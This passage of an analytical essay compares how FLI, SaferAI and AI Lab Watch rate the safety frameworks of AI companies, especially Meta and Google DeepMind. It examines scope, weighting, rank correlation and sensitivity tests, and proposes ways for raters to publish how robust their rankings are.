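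### Meta against Google DeepMind

Scope explains most of the difference between FLI's result and SaferAI's. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 in FLI's composite score, which averages six domains, so its lead across all six totals 4.14 points. In the frameworks domain, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta got a C-. If FLI rounds down, as it appears to, those two scores are less than 0.6 apart, so the frameworks domain accounts for at most about 15% of the lead. The rest comes from domains such as current harms and information sharing, where FLI looks at far more than the text of a framework.

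AI Lab Watch's published scores also support this. Google DeepMind beat Meta by 26% to 0% on planning, 13% to 0% on sharing information about risks and 5% to 0% on preparing for extreme security. With Stein-Perlman's weights, these three categories account for only about 3 points of the 15-point gap between the companies. Misuse prevention and scheming could add at most 2.7 points, the largest gap between any two companies in those categories. At least nine points must therefore come from risk assessment and boosting safety research.

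This fits the explanation from Stelling and colleagues, who graded only written commitments. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, which does not count toward its score in SaferAI's study.

In October 2024, when its ratings also covered system cards and research, SaferAI rated Google DeepMind's risk management "weak" and Meta's "very weak", according to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Meta moved ahead of Google DeepMind after SaferAI narrowed its scope to frameworks. However, Meta also published its first safety framework between the two ratings, so the narrower scope may not fully explain the change.

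Scope explains why Google DeepMind's large lead disappears in SaferAI's study, but not why Meta comes out ahead. Meta leads by only one point, and small differences in measurement or weighting could reverse the order.

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Meta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | +1 |
| Risk analysis | 27% | 21% | +6 |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | −7 |
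| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | +4 |
| Average | 21% | 20% | +1 |

Google DeepMind would take the lead if risk treatment had more than about 34% of the weight instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. A change to one criterion could also be enough. For example, explaining why a framework leaves out certain risks makes up 5% of the total, and Google DeepMind scored 10% or less on it. A score of 50% would have added at least two points to its total. Meta's score for risk analysis is 27% in the main results and 30% in the appendix, apparently by mistake. That difference changes Meta's total by 0.75 points, which is three quarters of the lead.

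It would be more accurate to call Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks tied. SaferAI and the other raters then disagree less than their rankings suggest. Google DeepMind does better than Meta overall, but its written commitments are no stronger.

### The same indicators with different judges

FLI's safety frameworks domain comes closest to a controlled comparison with SaferAI's ratings, because FLI's panel uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. This removes most of the difference in scope. Any remaining difference between the ratings should come from measurement and weight, unless the raters read different versions of the frameworks.

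The table compares SaferAI's scores with the panel's grades in three editions, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI's study | FLI frameworks grade, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ | C |
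| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ | D |

The panel and SaferAI agree about which companies are near the top and which are near the bottom, but not about Google DeepMind. In July 2025 the panel gave it the same grade as Meta, which is close to SaferAI's view. In December 2025 the panel graded it a full letter above Meta, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed.

The July 2026 grades are the hardest to compare with SaferAI's, because several of the documents had changed. SaferAI finished its assessment before February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April, and Anthropic replaced its policy too, so FLI's panel read newer texts. The panel praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", as SaferAI had, but objected that Meta didn't disclose its thresholds. It credited Google DeepMind for linking its protections to RAND's security levels. Reviewers who gave security a lot of weight could easily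 have put Google DeepMind ahead while agreeing with most of SaferAI's individual judgments. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, according to FLI, so its order may also have changed since the study.

The December 2025 edition is a better match for the study. It covered evidence up to November 8, 2025, so the panel and SaferAI probably read mostly the same texts. The panel still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

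Differences in weight probably can't explain all of that gap. Even if risk treatment had made up the whole score, Google DeepMind would have led Meta by only seven points on SaferAI's scale. OpenAI leads xAI by 17 points, and FLI's panel also gave those two a C+ and a D+. If 17 points are worth about one letter grade, seven points are worth about 0.4 of a grade, but a C+ and a D+ are more than 0.6 of a grade apart under FLI's apparent rounding rule. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that FLI's reviewers also thought better of Google DeepMind's framework, or worse of Meta's, than SaferAI's researchers did.

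One possible reason is that reviewers graded more than the text. In July 2026 they raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having safety teams, although neither company has a framework. Google DeepMind's reputation for safety research could have raised its grade in the same way, which would be a rater effect like the one in ESG ratings. FLI could check this by asking a few reviewers to grade the frameworks with the companies' names removed, but experts would probably recognize most of the frameworks.

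FLI's panel has also given the same framework different grades in different editions. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, and neither had changed by July 2026. OpenAI's grade rose from a C to a C+ between the first two editions in the table, and xAI's fell from a D+ to a D between the last two. Each change may have been only a few hundredths of a point across a grade boundary. Either could also reflect a new reviewer or, in xAI's case, higher expectations or a lower opinion of the company in general.

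### Similar orders, different levels

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the five companies that FLI and SaferAI share, the rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, each of which moves by one place. With $d_i$ as the difference between company $i$'s two ranks and $n$ as the number of companies, the correlation is:

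$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (1 + 1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

The result is the same whether FLI's ranking comes from its overall scores or its frameworks grades in July 2026.

A correlation of 0.9 shows little when only five companies are ranked. Of the 120 possible rankings, five would have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so two raters who ranked the companies at random would agree this well about 4% of the time. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this adds little because few people suspected the raters of ranking at random.

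The figure also depends heavily on individual companies. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scored xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10. With that order, the correlation between its overall ranking and SaferAI's would be 0.7. Much of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are first and second in both ratings. Among the other three companies, the correlation is only 0.5. Since FLI uses SaferAI's indicators, the two ratings could agree because they share the same mistakes.

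The evidence suggests that the companies' broad order holds under most changes of method, though the middle positions are much less certain. Anthropic comes first in SaferAI's study, in AI Lab Watch and in all three of the FLI editions compared here. xAI is last of the five in SaferAI's study and in FLI's latest edition.

Companies' scores vary far more between studies than their rankings do. OpenAI scored 83% in the study of the White House commitments, 33% in SaferAI's study and 17% in AI Lab Watch, ranking first, second and third respectively. An earlier assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based on 42 recommended policies, found that no company met more than 82% of best practices. A top score of 82% gives a very different impression of the industry from a top score of 34%, even though both raters were describing what companies say about their safety practices.

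The choice of rater can decide whether a company meets a requirement based on its score. Suppose a government agency bought AI only from companies that earned at least half of the available points. OpenAI's framework received a C+ from FLI's panel, which is at least 2.3 out of 4.3, or 53%, so OpenAI would qualify. Under SaferAI's criteria, the same framework scored 33%, so OpenAI would not qualify. The agency should choose a rater whose standard it agrees with and set the threshold only after reading what the scores mean.

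Companies' rankings are more stable than their scores because some choices affect every company similarly. A strict reviewer, a demanding standard or a rule that rounds down lowers most scores but leaves the ranking largely intact. Choices that favor one kind of company, such as crediting research or grading only written promises, can change the ranking too.

Another independent rating would help to test this pattern. A University of California, Berkeley assessment from April 2026 compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with recommended practices for general-purpose AI. It may have used Berkeley's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025) as its standard. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the assessment found "varying levels of alignment", which is consistent with any ranking of the four companies, but gives no scores. If scope is the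 main reason for the disagreement about Meta and Google, a rating based on written policies should put them close together, and one that also counts testing and research should put Google clearly ahead.

### Publishing a sensitivity test

A rater can show how much a ranking depends on the rater's choices by recalculating it with reasonable alternatives. The Leverhulme Centre published its spreadsheet, in which readers can enter different scores and see how the totals change. But most readers won't do this, so a rater should also publish its own recalculations.

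The table compares SaferAI's original ranking with eight alternatives. Four double the weight of one dimension relative to the others, and four leave one dimension out. The calculation uses the rounded scores in SaferAI's main results.

| Company | Published rank | Range in all nine versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 to 6 |
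| Google DeepMind | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| Microsoft | 6 (tied) | 4 to 9 |
| Amazon | 6 (tied) | 6 to 7 |
| xAI | 8 | 5 to 9 |
| Nvidia | 9 | 8 to 9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the top two places in every version, though not always in the same order. Microsoft and Amazon have the same published rank, but Microsoft's depends much more on the method. Microsoft scores well on risk treatment and badly on risk identification, while Amazon's scores are more even. Meta beats Google DeepMind in six versions, loses in two and ties in one.

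FLI's 2026 order for Meta and Google DeepMind would survive this kind of test, since Google DeepMind got the higher letter in every domain.

Changing the weights doesn't test measurement, which was the largest source of disagreement among ESG agencies. The best way to test it is to have other people score the same evidence. A cheaper way is to add random errors to the scores and see how often the order changes. Suppose each of SaferAI's 65 criteria had equal weight and each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is less than one step in the middle of SaferAI's scale. The error in the difference between two companies' totals would have a standard deviation of:

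$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{65}} \approx 1.75 \text{ points}$$

If Meta's true lead over Google DeepMind were one point, Google DeepMind would still score higher about 28% of the time. Anthropic's 14-point lead over Google DeepMind would almost never disappear. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because SaferAI's weights are unequal and a researcher who misreads a company's approach may misjudge several criteria at once.

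A full test would cover the other choices as well:

| Choice | An alternative to try |
|---|---|
| Rated unit | Use every model above a capability threshold instead of the flagship |
| Promises or conduct | Leave out indicators that rest only on written commitments |
| Evidence | Ignore survey answers that nobody outside the company can check |
| Silence | Replace zeros for missing information with an estimate |
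| Judges | Leave out each reviewer in turn |
| Weights | Double each domain's weight, then drop each domain |
| Cut-off date | Add major events from the weeks before publication |
| Scale | Round letter grades to the nearest value, which changes grades but not ranks |

FLI could run most of these tests without publishing any reviewer's individual grades. For each company, it would report the published rank, the lowest and highest ranks across the tests, and the choice that changed the company's rank most. A company that wants to challenge its grade may find the last item most useful, since it shows which choice is most worth disputing.

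Changing one choice at a time can miss the effect of combining them. A company might stay in fourth place if the rater either ignored survey answers or dropped a domain, but fall to seventh if the rater did both. Six choices with three options each give 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, versions of the rating, which a computer can calculate in seconds once the scores exist. The rater could then report how often each company beats the one below it.

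Those percentages would depend on which alternatives the rater includes, so they would not be probabilities that one company is safer than another. Adding ten versions that favor written promises would make Meta's position look more secure, and adding a few absurd weights would make every rank look uncertain. The rater should therefore choose the alternatives before scoring anyone and explain why a reasonable person might prefer each one. It should also decide beforehand when to call two companies tied, for example when their order reverses in more than a fifth of the versions. Under that rule, SaferAI would list Meta and Google DeepMind as tied for fourth, because Google DeepMind is ahead in two of the nine versions.
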